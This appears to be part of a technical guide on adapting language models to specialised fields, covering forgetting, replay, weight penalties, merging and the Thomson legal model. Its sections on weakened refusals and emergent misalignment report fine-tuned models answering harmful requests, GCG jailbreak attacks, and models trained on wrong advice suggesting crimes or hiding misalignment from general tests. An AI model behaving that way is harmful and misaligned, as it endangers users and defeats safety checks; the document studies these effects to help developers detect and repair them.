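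A language model can act as the checker instead. *VERIRL* (2025) replaces test programs with a trained reward model that scores Verilog code directly. *Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Expectation Reward* (2026) uses the model being trained as its own judge, measuring how consistent its answer is with a reference answer. This method still requires a reference answer, and a judge that misunderstands hydrogen cracking in the same way as the model will reward wrong answers about it.

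The remaining option is expert judgement, given as checklists or as choices between two answers. Thomson Reuters used both DPO and reinforcement learning for its legal model. In engineering, Kumar and colleagues plan to repeat their DPO stage with automotive pairs, which would show whether preferences from the field itself add more than eight correct answers.

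## Forgetting and weakened safeguards

ENGinius, the plant construction model, seems to have become worse at calculations during its fine-tuning and preference training. This kind of forgetting happens because each update lowers the loss on one batch by changing weights that the model also uses for grammar, arithmetic and French. If the batch contains only pump manuals, an update can make a correct French verb slightly less probable without raising the loss.

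Each step does little harm, so abilities usually erode gradually, some faster than others. *CapTrack* (Thede, Winzeck and colleagues, 2026) combined 28 public tests to measure this in seven Llama, Qwen and Gemma models trained further on legal or medical data. After training on legal data, an 80-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 0.4% higher on a broad knowledge test and 0.7% higher on following instructions, but its results on tests of stability across languages fell by 16.4%. A team that checked only English knowledge questions would have missed this loss, which occurred even though half of the fine-tuning examples were general ones.

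Supervised fine-tuning did the most damage in these experiments. DPO did less, and sometimes restored part of what fine-tuning had removed. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) cites a 2023 study in which forgetting worsened as model size increased from 1 to 7 billion parameters, but Thede and colleagues found no consistent link between forgetting and size.

### Facts the model still knows

Some apparent forgetting is only a change in how a model answers. In *Knowing but Not Saying*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) used LoRA to fine-tune three models on MedMCQA, a set of four-option medical exam questions. Each training answer gave the correct option and an explanation. They then tested the models on multiple-choice questions in non-medical subjects and on TriviaQA, which has general-knowledge questions that require a short answer and offer no options. The table shows the percentage of correct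 answers before and after fine-tuning.

| Model | Medical questions | Other subjects, multiple choice | TriviaQA, no options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 58.1 → 59.4 | 64.8 → 65.5 | 65.0 → 44.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 56.2 → 61.3 | 73.3 → 73.8 | 33.0 → 23.3 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 51.5 → 55.8 | 66.7 → 67.5 | 30.6 → 1.0 |

Medical scores rose, while open-recall scores fell by 10 to 30 points. Scores on the other multiple-choice tests hardly changed, except on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, where the larger Qwen model's score fell from 64.8 to 49.0.

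Chen, Wang and colleagues then examined 300 TriviaQA questions that Llama had answered correctly before fine-tuning and incorrectly after it. In 77% of them, the answer was marked wrong because of its format or length. For example, the model might begin with the right word and continue into an explanation, which the scoring rejects because it requires an exact match. With four example questions and answers in the prompt, the model answered 90% of the 300 correctly, so most of these facts were still in the model. But a maintenance system that reads a part number out of the model's reply would still fail on answers in the wrong format.

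### Replay

Replay mixes general text into the training data, so damage to the model's old abilities raises the loss. *Replay on Demand*, which comes partly from researchers at Thomson Reuters, measures the trade-off by training a 12-billion-parameter NVIDIA model on 12.4 billion tokens with different shares of legal and general text. The last column is the average drop across four groups of general tests.

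| Share of general text | Loss on legal text | Rise in loss on general text | Drop on general tests (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.492 | – | – |
| 0% | 0.972 | 0.553 | 12.2 |
| 10% | 0.967 | 0.125 | 6.7 |
| 20% | 0.970 | 0.082 | 5.5 |
| 50% | 0.992 | 0.024 | 3.6 |

Making general text 10% of the training mix nearly halved the drop on general tests, and the model learned the legal text just as well. At 50%, it learned the legal text slightly less well and still lost 3.6 points on general tests. Doubling the compute, so that the model could train on all the legal and general text, gave a legal loss of 0.976 and a drop of 4.6 points.

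The *Replay on Demand* method chooses the mix of general and legal text during training. It scores each general passage by how much its loss has risen since training began, and each legal passage by how far its loss is above that of a model trained only on legal text. The highest-scoring half of the candidates goes into the batch. The share of replayed general text starts at zero and grows as forgetting appears. Over the whole legal run it averaged 21%, and the drop was 4.9 points, compared with 5.5 for a fixed 20%. That difference could be chance, because each setting was run only once. The method's main attraction is that nobody has to guess the ratio beforehand, but it needs a second trained model and extra computing to score the passages.

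Companies often can't replay a model's original training text because the developer hasn't published it. NVIDIA's text worked fairly well as a substitute for Qwen's. With 10% replay, the drop in a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model's scores on general tests shrank from 14.7 points to 7.0. The base model can also write its own replay material. The *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026) describes using the unmodified model to generate examples of the skills its developers wanted to keep, such as chat and reasoning. In the experiments in *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026), self-written examples fully preserved performance on earlier tasks.

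The choice of replay text matters, though. When Chen, Wang and colleagues added 10,000 Wikipedia passages to the medical fine-tuning data, Llama's TriviaQA score fell further, from 44.0 to 32.9. The passages trained the model to continue long prose, which probably made short answers even rarer.

### Small updates and penalties for drifting

The simplest restraint is a low learning rate, at the price of slower learning. The experiments in *Forgetting in Language Models* used 10⁻⁵ throughout. A penalty can instead restrict particular changes. Elastic weight consolidation, the best-known version, adds a term to the loss on the new material:

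$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{new}} + \frac{c}{2}\sum_i F_i\left(\theta_i - \theta_i^{0}\right)^2$$

Here θᵢ⁰ is a weight's original value, c sets the strength of the penalty, and Fᵢ estimates how much the weight matters to old abilities. If c is 1 and two weights each move by 0.1, the one with F = 10 adds 0.05 to the loss and the one with F = 0.1 adds 0.0005. Training can therefore change the second weight with almost no penalty. In *Full-Parameter Continual Pretraining of Gemma2* (2025), the importance estimates came from MMLU, a collection of academic multiple-choice questions.

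The usual estimate of F gives the least protection to the facts that the model knows best. It averages the squared gradients of the loss on old examples, and an example that the model already predicts confidently has almost no gradient. *Improved Elastic Weight Consolidation as an Optimization Constraint for Continual Learning* (2026) points out that such examples barely contribute to the estimate, although later training can still erase them. For a token predicted with probability 0.99, the squared gradient at the model's output is about 1/2,500 of that for a token predicted with probability 0.5.

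Chen, Wang and colleagues avoided the problem by penalising changes in predictions. At each position in the Wikipedia passages, they compared the adapted model's probabilities p with the original model's probabilities q:

$$D = \sum_j p_j \log\frac{p_j}{q_j}$$

If the original model gives two possible words probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the adapted model gives each 0.5, then D = 0.5 log(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 log(0.5/0.1) = 0.51. Identical predictions give zero. With this penalty, Llama scored 51.6 on TriviaQA, recovering about a third of its loss, and its medical score was slightly higher than without the penalty. The smallest Qwen model recovered from 1.0 to 9.0, still far below its original 30.6, and the middle one hardly improved. Training took at most 1.4 hours longer. Similar penalties also helped with Chen's analog circuit model and in the experiments of Kaplan and colleagues. In tests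 by Thede and colleagues, however, regularisation, the general name for such restraints, reduced forgetting only by giving up some of what the models had gained.

### Model merging

Merging repairs a model after training by combining its weights with those of the original. The simplest method takes a weighted average:

$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = (1-t)\,\theta_{\text{original}} + t\,\theta_{\text{adapted}}$$

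*Replay on Demand* includes merges of the original NVIDIA model with the version trained only on legal text.

| Share of the adapted model (t) | Loss on legal text | Rise in loss on general text | Drop on general tests (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.225 | 0.038 | 0.0 |
| 0.4 | 1.100 | 0.135 | 0.5 |
| 0.6 | 1.013 | 0.256 | 3.0 |
| 0.8 | 0.970 | 0.390 | 6.4 |
| 1.0 | 0.972 | 0.553 | 12.2 |

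At t = 0.8 the merged model predicts legal text as well as the fully adapted one and loses about half as much on general tests. At t = 0.4 it keeps three quarters of the legal improvement and loses half a point, less than any replay run. Replay is better for a team that wants nearly all the legal gain. Merging needs no training, so a team can make several versions in an afternoon and test each one.

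Averaging two vectors that point in different directions produces a shorter vector. Spherical interpolation avoids this by moving along an arc from one to the other:

$$\mathrm{slerp}(a,b;t) = \frac{\sin((1-t)\Omega)}{\sin\Omega}\,a + \frac{\sin(t\Omega)}{\sin\Omega}\,b, \qquad \cos\Omega = \frac{a\cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert}$$

The vectors a = (1, 0) and b = (0.6, 0.8) both have length 1. Their dot product is 0.6, so the angle Ω between them is 53.13° and sin Ω is 0.8. Halfway between them, at t = 0.5, both multipliers are sin(26.57°)/0.8 = 0.559. The result is 0.559 × (1.6, 0.8) = (0.894, 0.447), which also has length 1. The plain average, (0.8, 0.4), has length 0.894.

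The difference is much smaller for real models. Ueda, Portet and colleagues (2025) found in *Merging Continual Pretraining Models for Domain-Specialized LLMs* that merging often failed badly when the cosine between two models' weights was below 0.978. At 0.978, the plain average of two equally long vectors is only 0.6% too short, so the choice between the two formulas hardly matters for models similar enough to merge well.

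*Domain Adaptation of Llama3-70B-Instruct through Continual Pre-Training and Model Merging* (Siriwardhana, McQuade and colleagues, 2024) describes an early large test by the company Arcee, which continued the pre-training of Meta's model on 20 billion tokens, almost all from companies' filings with the US financial regulator. The model's scores fell on all four groups of general tests, even though it got better at predicting general text. Damage to skills such as following instructions may therefore not show up in the loss on general text.

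They then merged the model with the original using TIES, a method that keeps only the largest weight changes and follows the majority when several adapted models disagree about the direction of a change. Merging recovered much of the lost general ability. It made the model slightly worse at predicting filings, though still better than the original. On one test of questions about financial tables and text, the adapted model improved substantially only after merging, apparently because financial knowledge helped little on that test until the model regained its general skills.

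Ueda and colleagues merged versions of Llama 3 8B that other groups had trained on finance, mathematics and Japanese. Averaged over 18 financial tasks, the original model scored 24.9 and the finance version 35.9. A merge with 70% of the finance version's weight changes scored 36.5. Adding the mathematics version raised this to 38.9, and adding the Japanese version as well lowered it to 37.8. They tried nine settings for each merge and reported the best, which favours merging. The 0.6 gain from restoring some of the original model is therefore weak evidence that doing so helps. They attribute the gain to recovered general knowledge, but they tested only financial tasks.

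Merging also changed individual answers unpredictably. One question asked for the change from −46 to 20. The finance and mathematics models both failed, but the merged model correctly answered 66. Another asked for revenue growth from 1,114 to 2,000. The mathematics model gave the correct 79.5%, but the merged model needlessly rescaled one of the figures and answered 0.81%.

### Weakened refusals

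Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, and further training can also weaken this habit. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight chat models on only harmless data, producing 138 versions. In 84 of them, the share of harmful requests that the model answered rose by at least ten percentage points. Llama 3.1 8B answered 0.7% before fine-tuning. It answered between 34% and 59% after LoRA training on 1,600 examples of ordinary instructions and answers, and between 54% and 84% after full fine-tuning.

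General instruction data caused most of the harm. School mathematics and medical exam questions usually caused little, although mathematics weakened one model, OLMo 2, by 23 to 35 points. *RefusalGuard* (2026), however, reports that LoRA training on the same mathematics problems substantially reduced the safety of two models, including Llama 3.1 8B. A company's support answers probably resemble general instructions more than exam questions, so training on them is likely to have the larger effect. Repeating the same training with a different random seed changed the share by a median of 5 points and by as many as 26, so a safety test on one run is weak evidence about the next.

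Cao and colleagues also tested whether the fine-tuned models still recognised harmful requests. They trained a simple classifier on each original model's internal activations to separate harmful from harmless requests, then applied it unchanged to the fine-tuned versions. At the end of the request, the classifier worked as well as before in all 138 fine-tuned models. Just before the answer began, the separation between harmful and harmless requests had shrunk to a median of 38% of its original size in the models that refused less, compared with 87% in the others. The fine-tuned models still carried the information that a request was harmful but acted on it less often.

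This suggests that a repair can strengthen the link to refusal without retraining. Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*, take the difference between the original model's average activations on harmful and harmless requests, which gives a refusal direction r. They then edit the fine-tuned model's weights in one layer so that an output h becomes

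$$h' = h + \alpha\,(r^{\top}\Pi h)\,r$$

Π projects h onto the directions most active on harmful requests, and α sets the strength of the push towards refusal. The push is strong for harmful requests, which have a large component along these directions, and almost zero for harmless ones.

The tests covered publicly available medical, legal and financial versions of Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2 9B. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that each version answered before and after the repair. The last column gives the results under GCG, an automated attack that searches for extra text to make a model comply.

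| Model | Harmful requests from its own field | General harmful requests with GCG |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, medical | 28.8 → 11.6 | 31 → 6 |
| Llama 2, law | 17.0 → 6.5 | 66 → 43 |
| Llama 2, finance | 8.5 → 7.0 | 62 → 47 |
| Gemma 2, medical | 20.0 → 5.4 | 36 → 0 |
| Gemma 2, finance | 71.8 → 7.0 | 66 → 1 |

Without an attack, all three Llama versions already refused every general harmful request, but the medical version answered more than a quarter of the harmful medical requests. It would have passed a safety test that used only general requests. The repair helped the financial version least, and two other attacks succeeded against it exactly as often as before.

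Medical test scores stayed the same after the repair, and legal and financial scores rose or fell by about three points at most. General scores mostly changed by less than four points, though the financial Gemma model fell from 91 to 86 on a reading test. On 1,000 harmless requests, the repair raised unnecessary refusals by at most 1.3 points, compared with an average of 15 points for SafeMERGE, which merges selected layers to restore safety. The effect on conversations over several turns is less certain. The financial Gemma model's score for remembering earlier instructions fell from 29 to 13 and the medical one's rose from 10 to 24, but all the models did poorly on this test. The repair needs separate settings for each model.

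### Wrong answers in the training data

Training a model on wrong answers in one narrow field can change its behaviour on unrelated subjects, a different kind of damage called emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) generated 6,000 requests in each of eight fields, including health, law, mathematics and car maintenance, with a correct, an obviously wrong and a subtly wrong answer to each. GPT-4o became broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on wrong answers from any of the fields, but not after fine-tuning on correct ones. When a user who needed money quickly asked for ideas, a version trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank.

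Subtle errors did slightly more harm than obvious ones. This is a problem for technical collections because a reviewer will catch absurd advice more easily than a plausible but incorrect torque value. The effect also appears in other models. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026), OLMo 3 7B gave misaligned answers more than 40% of the time after training on wrong advice about cars, careers or education, up from under 5% before. Reinforcement learning also caused the effect when the grader rewarded wrong answers, so a badly designed checker carries some of the same risk.

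Wang and colleagues traced much of the effect to a feature in GPT-4o's activations that they call a "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the ordinary model misaligned, and suppressing it made the misaligned versions behave better. Training on wrong answers therefore seems to activate a character that the model had already learned from its original training text, which would explain why training on bad car advice also affects answers about money.

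A technical dataset with ordinary mistakes is a milder case than these datasets, in which every answer was wrong, because the effect depends on the share of wrong answers. With data written by people, Wang and colleagues found broad misalignment only if the fine-tuned model was also slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned. Chen's hand check of the analog circuit examples found faults in 43 of 500, and no experiment described here shows that this share is enough to cause broad misalignment. Checking is still worthwhile because wrong answers make a model worse at engineering even if they don't misalign it.

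Attempts to repair misalignment can seem more successful than they are. In Wang and colleagues' tests, 200 good examples completely suppressed the misalignment caused by insecure code. But *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) cites later work in which diluting the bad data, or training on harmless data afterwards, made the misalignment disappear on general tests while leaving it intact on prompts that resembled the bad examples. A model adapted to car repair therefore needs safety tests that include questions about cars.

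*Knowingly Wrong* also describes a way to flag suspicious datasets before training, by measuring how far their examples point along directions in the model's activations that correspond to bad traits. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) pairs each harmful dataset with a matched harmless one to separate the effect of bad content from that of fine-tuning itself. A company could run a small version of this comparison by training one copy of its model on examples engineers have checked and another on unchecked examples of the same kind, then asking both the same questions.

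## How Thomson Reuters combined the methods in its Thomson model

Thomson Reuters publishes the Westlaw legal database, tax guidance and the Reuters news service. To build its Thomson model, the company used nearly every method described so far, one after another. Chen and colleagues documented the stages, costs and results. The model's field is law, but engineering firms, like Thomson Reuters, have private archives, expert staff and rules that go out of date.

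The base model was Qwen3.5-397B, an open-weight model that already followed instructions. It uses only about 17 billion of its 397 billion parameters for each token.

### Stages and costs

| Stage | What the model trained on | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Realignment of values | Answers edited to follow a public constitution | 210 |
| Continued pre-training | 200 billion tokens of company and general text | 36,300 |
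| Merging | Nothing | – |
| General DPO | Preference pairs on law, mathematics, safety and other subjects | 400 |
| Research DPO | Preference pairs from research tasks with tools | 600 |
| General reinforcement learning | Single answers, scored mostly by LLM judges | 15,400 |
| Research reinforcement learning | Whole research tasks with tools | 35,100 |

The final run lasted about three weeks and cost under $450,000 in GPU time. That was about 1% of the roughly $40 million spent on the whole project, which included staff, legal experts, outside partners and earlier experiments. At most three dozen engineers and scientists worked on the model, with no more than 368 NVIDIA B200 processors at a time. This version took them three months.

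The rule of thumb for training compute gives about 2 × 10²² operations for one pass over 200 billion tokens, counting only the 17 billion parameters in use. Chen and colleagues estimate 2.5 × 10²³ operations from processor time, so here too the rule gives only a minimum.

### Realigning the model's values

Qwen3.5 scored 51.5% on a test of political neutrality, which is awkward for the owner of a news agency. With Imperial College London, the team moved the model towards the Public AI Constitution, an openly drafted statement of how a model should behave. They compared the model's internal activations on politically sensitive prompts and on neutral ones, and took the difference between the averages as a direction v. They then edited weight matrices W to remove part of the output along v:

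$$W' = W + b\,(v^{\top}W), \qquad v^{\top}b = -\lambda$$

With λ = 0.8, a fifth of the component along v remains. The team chose b to put more of the change into the parts of the output that affect the model's predictions least, much as elastic weight consolidation protects important weights. For the same drop in unwanted answers, this disturbed the model's other predictions 51–80% less than the simplest choice, b = −λv. The team then ran one pass of DPO on pairs containing the model's original answer and one revised to fit the constitution.

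The team named the result Snowdon. In their first checks, its general abilities stayed within a point of Qwen's, and its refusal rate for unsafe requests fell by only 0.8 points. The losses were larger in broader tests. The share of adversarial prompts that the model handled safely fell from 95.9% to 78.8%, and its score on a benchmark of multi-step legal tasks from the software company Harvey fell from 70.6 to 56.3. The cheapest stage of training was also one of the most harmful, although later stages repaired most of the damage.

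### Continued pre-training on the archive

The team and a partner, DatologyAI, selected 200 billion tokens from a pool of more than 19 trillion tokens of public and company text. One third was company documents, one third rewritten versions of those documents, and one third general text for replay. Kardos-Nyheim (2026) writes in *How we built Thomson* that the company has used less than ten per cent of its content so far. He expects the rest to improve the model where it is still weak, but no published experiment tests this.

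The software removed duplicates and any document that shared 13 consecutive words with a test. It also favoured documents that resembled the tasks the model would do. In one example of rewriting, a dense court opinion on prisoners' transfers became a case study with key questions, an analysis, and questions and answers at the end. Training on raw text damages a model that already follows instructions. The rewritten text is closer to what such a model saw in its earlier training.

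The quality of the replay text also mattered. In trials on 8-billion-parameter models, replacing a public replay collection with one from DatologyAI raised scores by an average of 5.4 points on coding tests and by 7.2 points on questions about medical abstracts.

The team set the learning rate using short pilot runs. After a warm-up, the rate fell in proportion to 1/√t, where t is the number of steps so far, so the team could lengthen the run without changing the schedule. Over the last fifth of the run, the rate fell linearly to its minimum.

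### Merging as the step that made pre-training pay

Chen and colleagues first tried to limit forgetting with LoRA, lower learning rates and shorter runs. Each protected general abilities but reduced what the model learned about law by a similar amount. After DPO and reinforcement learning, none of these versions did better on legal or general tests than a model that had skipped continued pre-training.

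Thomson Reuters then made continued pre-training more intensive and averaged the resulting weights with those from before it. To find the best combination, the team tried four learning rates from 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 2 × 10⁻⁵, four amounts of text from 20 to 200 billion tokens, and a range of merging ratios, and gave every version the same training afterwards. Intensive pre-training followed by a merge that kept only a smaller part of its changes did best on both legal and general tests.

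This is the project's best evidence that the archive helped. A company that trains a model on its manuals and sees no improvement could be wrong to conclude that the documents are useless, because they may help after a merge. Chen and colleagues report the results on a standardised scale, however, so the size of the gain in test points is unknown.

### Why there was no separate supervised stage

The team skipped a separate supervised fine-tuning stage because, in their trials, it quickly weakened general abilities even when the data were broad and included replay. They give no figures for these trials. They cite *CapTrack*, where supervised fine-tuning also did the most damage, but some of the same people worked on both projects.

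They did keep some supervised learning. The rewritten documents already contained questions and answers, and the DPO loss had an extra term that rewards imitating the better answer:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\left(\beta\left[\bar h(y^+) - \bar h(y^-)\right]\right) + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(y^+)$$

Here h̄ measures how much more probable an answer has become since the stage began, averaged over its tokens so that long answers don't count for more. The last term is the supervised fine-tuning loss on the better answer. In the general DPO stage, α was large for collections with one correct answer or a strict format, and small or zero for those with several possible good answers.

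The extra term also corrects a weakness of plain DPO, whose loss depends only on the gap between the two replies' changes in log-probability. In the earlier example, the better reply's log-probability rose by 4 and the worse one's fell by 6. Plain DPO would give the same loss if they fell by 2 and 12, even though the better reply would then have become less probable.

### Turning documents and expert judgement into preferences

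For the general DPO stage, a model wrote questions that could be answered from an expert-written document, and included all the necessary facts in each question. The model in training then reasoned about the question without seeing the document. After each step, a critic with the document gave one hint, such as a missing point or an error to fix. A judge, also with the document, then compared several models' answers and picked a better and a worse one.

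A second method used the structure of court opinions, in which facts raise issues and rules settle them. In one case, prosecutors had allegedly directed a police investigation before charging anyone, and the question was whether they had qualified immunity from being sued. The better answer listed the rules the court applied to this issue, and the worse answer listed other rules from the same opinion, such as when a city is liable for its employees. Both sets fit the topic, so the model has to learn which rules apply to the facts. Of all the training in the project, this comes closest to practising decisions. An engineering firm could build similar pairs from failure reports that record symptoms, measurements, the cause and the repair, provided the software that extracts these items makes few mistakes.

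According to Kardos-Nyheim, partner-level lawyers spent months writing checklists of what answers to hard research questions should contain. A good answer might need fifteen components, and a plausible one might have nine. Other lawyers spent thousands of hours choosing between answers for a particular client and stage of a case. He gives the example of an indemnity, a promise to cover another party's losses. It deserves close attention in most commercial contracts but rarely in a confidentiality agreement, and a model trained only on legal doctrine will flag it in both.

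The team tried many mixes of preference data on a 35-billion-parameter model to find the best one. That mix did worse on the large model than a hand-picked one, so the team had to continue the search on the large model. Companies that tune their data on a small model to save money may also find that the best mix there is not the best for a larger model.

The research DPO stage trained the model to use its search tools instead of answering from memory. On Reuters research questions, Qwen3.5 answered without using the search tools it had 81.4% of the time, and typically cited about seven invented web addresses. After the general DPO stage, the rate of answering without searching was 14.0%. Each preference pair in the research stage contrasted an answer written from memory with a call to the search tool at the same point in the task.

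### Reinforcement learning with research tools

The general stage scored single answers, mostly with LLM judges. For legal reasoning and drafting, a judge gave each answer marks from 1 to 7 on four to six criteria, and the software combined them with a geometric mean. A serious weakness lowers a geometric mean more than an ordinary average. For example, marks of 7, 7, 7 and 1 give 4.3 instead of 5.5. A draft of the wrong kind of document scored zero, however good it was.

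Before using a judge, the team had it score the same answers several times. If the repeated scores for one answer varied as much as the scores of different answers, the team changed the judge or its instructions, because the model would otherwise have learned from noise.

To reward accurate citations, the software split a report into separate claims and checked each against the document it cited. A supported claim scored 1, a partly supported one 0.5, one without a citation 0.1, one with an irrelevant citation 0.05 and a contradicted one 0. While a 35-billion-parameter version trained on this reward, the share of supported claims rose from 47% to 65% and the share without a citation fell from 13% to about 1%. The share contradicted by the cited source hardly changed.

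In the research stage, the model carried out whole legal research tasks, searching licensed databases and writing a report. On 45 test tasks, this stage raised the share of claims that the cited sources supported from 0.62 to 0.80 and coverage of the experts' checklists from 0.71 to 0.79.

### Results against the base model

| Test | Qwen3.5 | After realignment | Thomson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of ten legal tests | 73.3 | 72.7 | 78.4 |
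| Harvey legal agent benchmark | 70.6 | 56.3 | 85.7 |
| LegalBench (legal reasoning) | 78.8 | 82.8 | 82.3 |
| Coding | 43.9 | 40.9 | 39.9 |
| Factuality | 76.2 | 71.7 | 73.7 |
| Political neutrality | 51.5 | 85.3 | 97.3 |
| Long documents | 53.0 | 74.6 | 75.3 |
| Average of 24 tests | 73.0 | 73.6 | 78.5 |

Thomson improved on all ten legal tests, and its legal average rose by about five points. The Harvey benchmark accounts for more than a quarter of that rise. The overall average is less informative, because more than half of its increase comes from the tests of political neutrality and long documents. Realignment included no training on long documents, so Qwen's low score on them may reflect a fault in that test run.

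Almost all of the coding loss is on command-line tasks, where the score fell from 54.0 to 48.3. The score for repairing real software barely changed. A similar loss on command-line tasks would hurt an engineering model that has to run simulation programs.

It is unclear whether factuality fell at all. Elsewhere in their report, Chen and colleagues compare Thomson with Qwen on a smaller set of tests, where Qwen's factuality score works out at 71.6, which would make Thomson's 73.7 a gain. Because two measurements of the same model can differ like this, there is reason to distrust any change of two or three points.

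Thomson also seems to have become worse at handling requests for a legal argument that relies on an overruled case. The model should refuse such a request or explain the problem. Chen and colleagues combine this test with one of spotting missing facts. The combined score fell from 66.7 to 60.3, although the missing-facts score rose from 52.7 to 57.9. If the two tests count equally, the overruled-case score fell from about 81 to 63. The equivalent mistake in engineering would be to write a calculation to a withdrawn standard because the customer asked for it.

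### Which stage produced which gain

The scores after realignment show that all of the gain on LegalBench came before the model was trained on any of the company's archive, so legal text can't explain it. Three quarters of the coding loss also came before that training.

The general DPO stage raised the summarisation score by 5.6% and the legal reasoning score by 4.7%, relative to the scores just before it. However, these scores rose by only 2.4% and 3.4% between the end of realignment and the finished model. Unless the tests differed, DPO partly repaired losses from continued pre-training.

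The experiments don't separate the sources of the largest gain, the 29 points on the Harvey benchmark after realignment. Results from a smaller model hint that the research DPO stage may have contributed. Thomson Reuters' *Thomson-1.0-Small* describes a 35-billion-parameter version that went through the same kinds of training but, according to Chen and colleagues, without that stage. It gained only 3.9 points over its own base model on this benchmark, against 15.1 for the large one. But it was also trained with much less computing time, and realignment hadn't lowered its score.

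The team also had Qwen, the base model, write three answers and combine them into one. Across four groups of mostly legal tests, this scored 71.2, compared with 65.1 for a single answer from Qwen and 71.9 for a single answer from Thomson. On these tests, the method therefore achieved most of the gain from training without any further training, but it used about four times as much compute per question. Thomson scored 73.9 with the same method.

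For legal research, the documents seem to have mattered more than the training. Kardos-Nyheim reports that 83% of Thomson's claims were supported by its sources, compared with 65% and 68% for leading models that searched the open web. Qwen, using the same databases as Thomson, scored 85%. Training improved coverage of the experts' checklists from 82% to 87%.

### The blind comparison with rival systems

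The company also asked 35 attorney editors, who write and edit legal reference material, to compare Thomson with five rival systems. The editors wrote 3,035 requests from their daily work, 2,009 of them legal. For each request they saw two unlabelled answers in random order, one from Thomson and one from a randomly chosen rival, and said which they preferred. The table shows how often, in percent, they chose Thomson, neither or the rival.

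| Rival | Legal requests | General requests |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 63 / 8 / 29 | 59 / 13 / 27 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 64 / 9 / 28 | 43 / 18 / 40 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 57 / 10 / 33 | 47 / 19 / 34 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 63 / 10 / 26 | 46 / 17 / 37 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 54 / 16 / 30 | 50 / 19 / 31 |

The editors' preference for Thomson's answers to legal requests is too large and consistent to be due to chance. There were only about 200 general requests for each rival, so the 43–40 result against GPT-5.6 Terra is effectively a draw. On legal requests, the editors rated Thomson's answers 5 to 10 points higher than the rivals' for completeness but within about two points for legal soundness, so they preferred fuller answers that were about as likely to be right.

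Thomson could search licensed legal databases and Reuters news, while its rivals could search the web. The study therefore compares whole systems, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. To isolate the effect of training, they would have needed to include Qwen in the comparison with the same databases and instructions.

Thomson Reuters compared the full system with reduced versions. On legal requests, the editors preferred the full system to a version with only news search, by 57% to 24%, which suggests that the legal databases helped. But they preferred it to the model with no tools by only 41% to 40%. These results are hard to reconcile unless news search alone made legal answers worse.

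The raters may not have been neutral either. The 35 were probably Thomson Reuters staff, since the company employs about 1,500 attorney-editors. They could also have told which system wrote an answer from any links to Westlaw.

### Tests by outsiders

Most of the figures above come from Thomson Reuters' own evaluation, and many of the tests are its own. The company also ran seven public legal benchmarks, where Thomson beat Qwen on six and raised the average score from 63.2 to 69.6.

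In tests by Vals AI, an independent testing company, Thomson scored 73.4% on legal research, 44.0% on tax questions and 39.0% on financial analysis with single answers. When the model combined several attempts, the scores rose to 78.6%, 52.8% and 42.1%. These results measure how well the finished model performs, but not how much the training added, because Chen and colleagues list no matching Vals scores for Qwen. Outsiders can compare the 35-billion-parameter version with its base model, because the weights of both are public.

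## Choosing between continued pre-training, fine-tuning, retrieval and a stronger model

Thomson Reuters spent about $40 million and could use nearly every method at once. A maintenance department or a small design firm has to decide how to spend a much smaller budget. It can train a model on its documents or on worked examples, connect a general model to a search system, or pay for a better general model. Many firms combine these options, and each adds its own costs.

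| | Continued pre-training | Supervised fine-tuning | Retrieval | Stronger general model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What it adds | The field's vocabulary and facts | Answer format and practice at particular tasks | The exact text of relevant documents | Better reasoning and wider public knowledge |
| Data needed | Millions to billions of tokens, often rewritten | Hundreds to tens of thousands of worked examples | Clean, current documents | None |
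| Main cost | Processor time, again for each new base model | Experts' time, again when the task changes | A search system and longer prompts | A higher price per question |
| Updating | Train again | Train again | Replace the document | Wait for the developer |
| Tracing an answer to its source | Unreliable | Unreliable | Can show the passage | Unreliable without search |
| Speed | Same as the base model | Same as the base model | Slightly slower with one search, minutes with many | Often slower |
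| Privacy | Documents can stay in-house | Documents can stay in-house | Depends on who runs the model | Questions usually go to another company |

Training in-house keeps documents away from other companies but can expose them to employees who aren't allowed to see them. A search system can check whether a user may open a document before retrieving it. A model trained on every contract and incident report has no such check, and may repeat a restricted figure to anyone who asks.

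### Questions that need several facts

Early comparisons of training with retrieval, such as Ovadia and colleagues' *Fine-Tuning or Retrieval?* (2024), mostly used questions that required a single fact. In *Fine-Tuning vs. RAG for Multi-Hop Question Answering with Novel Knowledge* (2026), Yang, Song and colleagues note that these comparisons often found retrieval as good as training or better, and test whether this still holds when a question requires several facts. RAG stands for retrieval-augmented generation, the usual technical name for retrieval.

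One study compared continued pre-training, retrieval and supervised fine-tuning as ways of giving new facts to two Llama 2 models and a Mistral model, each with 7 billion parameters. The facts came from Wikipedia descriptions of events in 2024, all too recent for the models' pre-training. GPT-4 and DeepSeek-R1 wrote over 10,000 four-option questions about these events, so guessing would score 25%. The unadapted models scored 28–33%. Continued pre-training raised this to 32–39%, retrieval to 65–75% and supervised fine-tuning to 81–88%.

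The fine-tuning scores are probably higher than they would be elsewhere. GPT-4 and DeepSeek-R1 generated their questions from the same short passages, and the fine-tuned models were trained on DeepSeek-R1's questions and tested on GPT-4's, so the training questions covered the same events as the test. The fine-tuned models also chose between the options through an extra layer trained for that purpose, while the others had to generate the letter of the right option.

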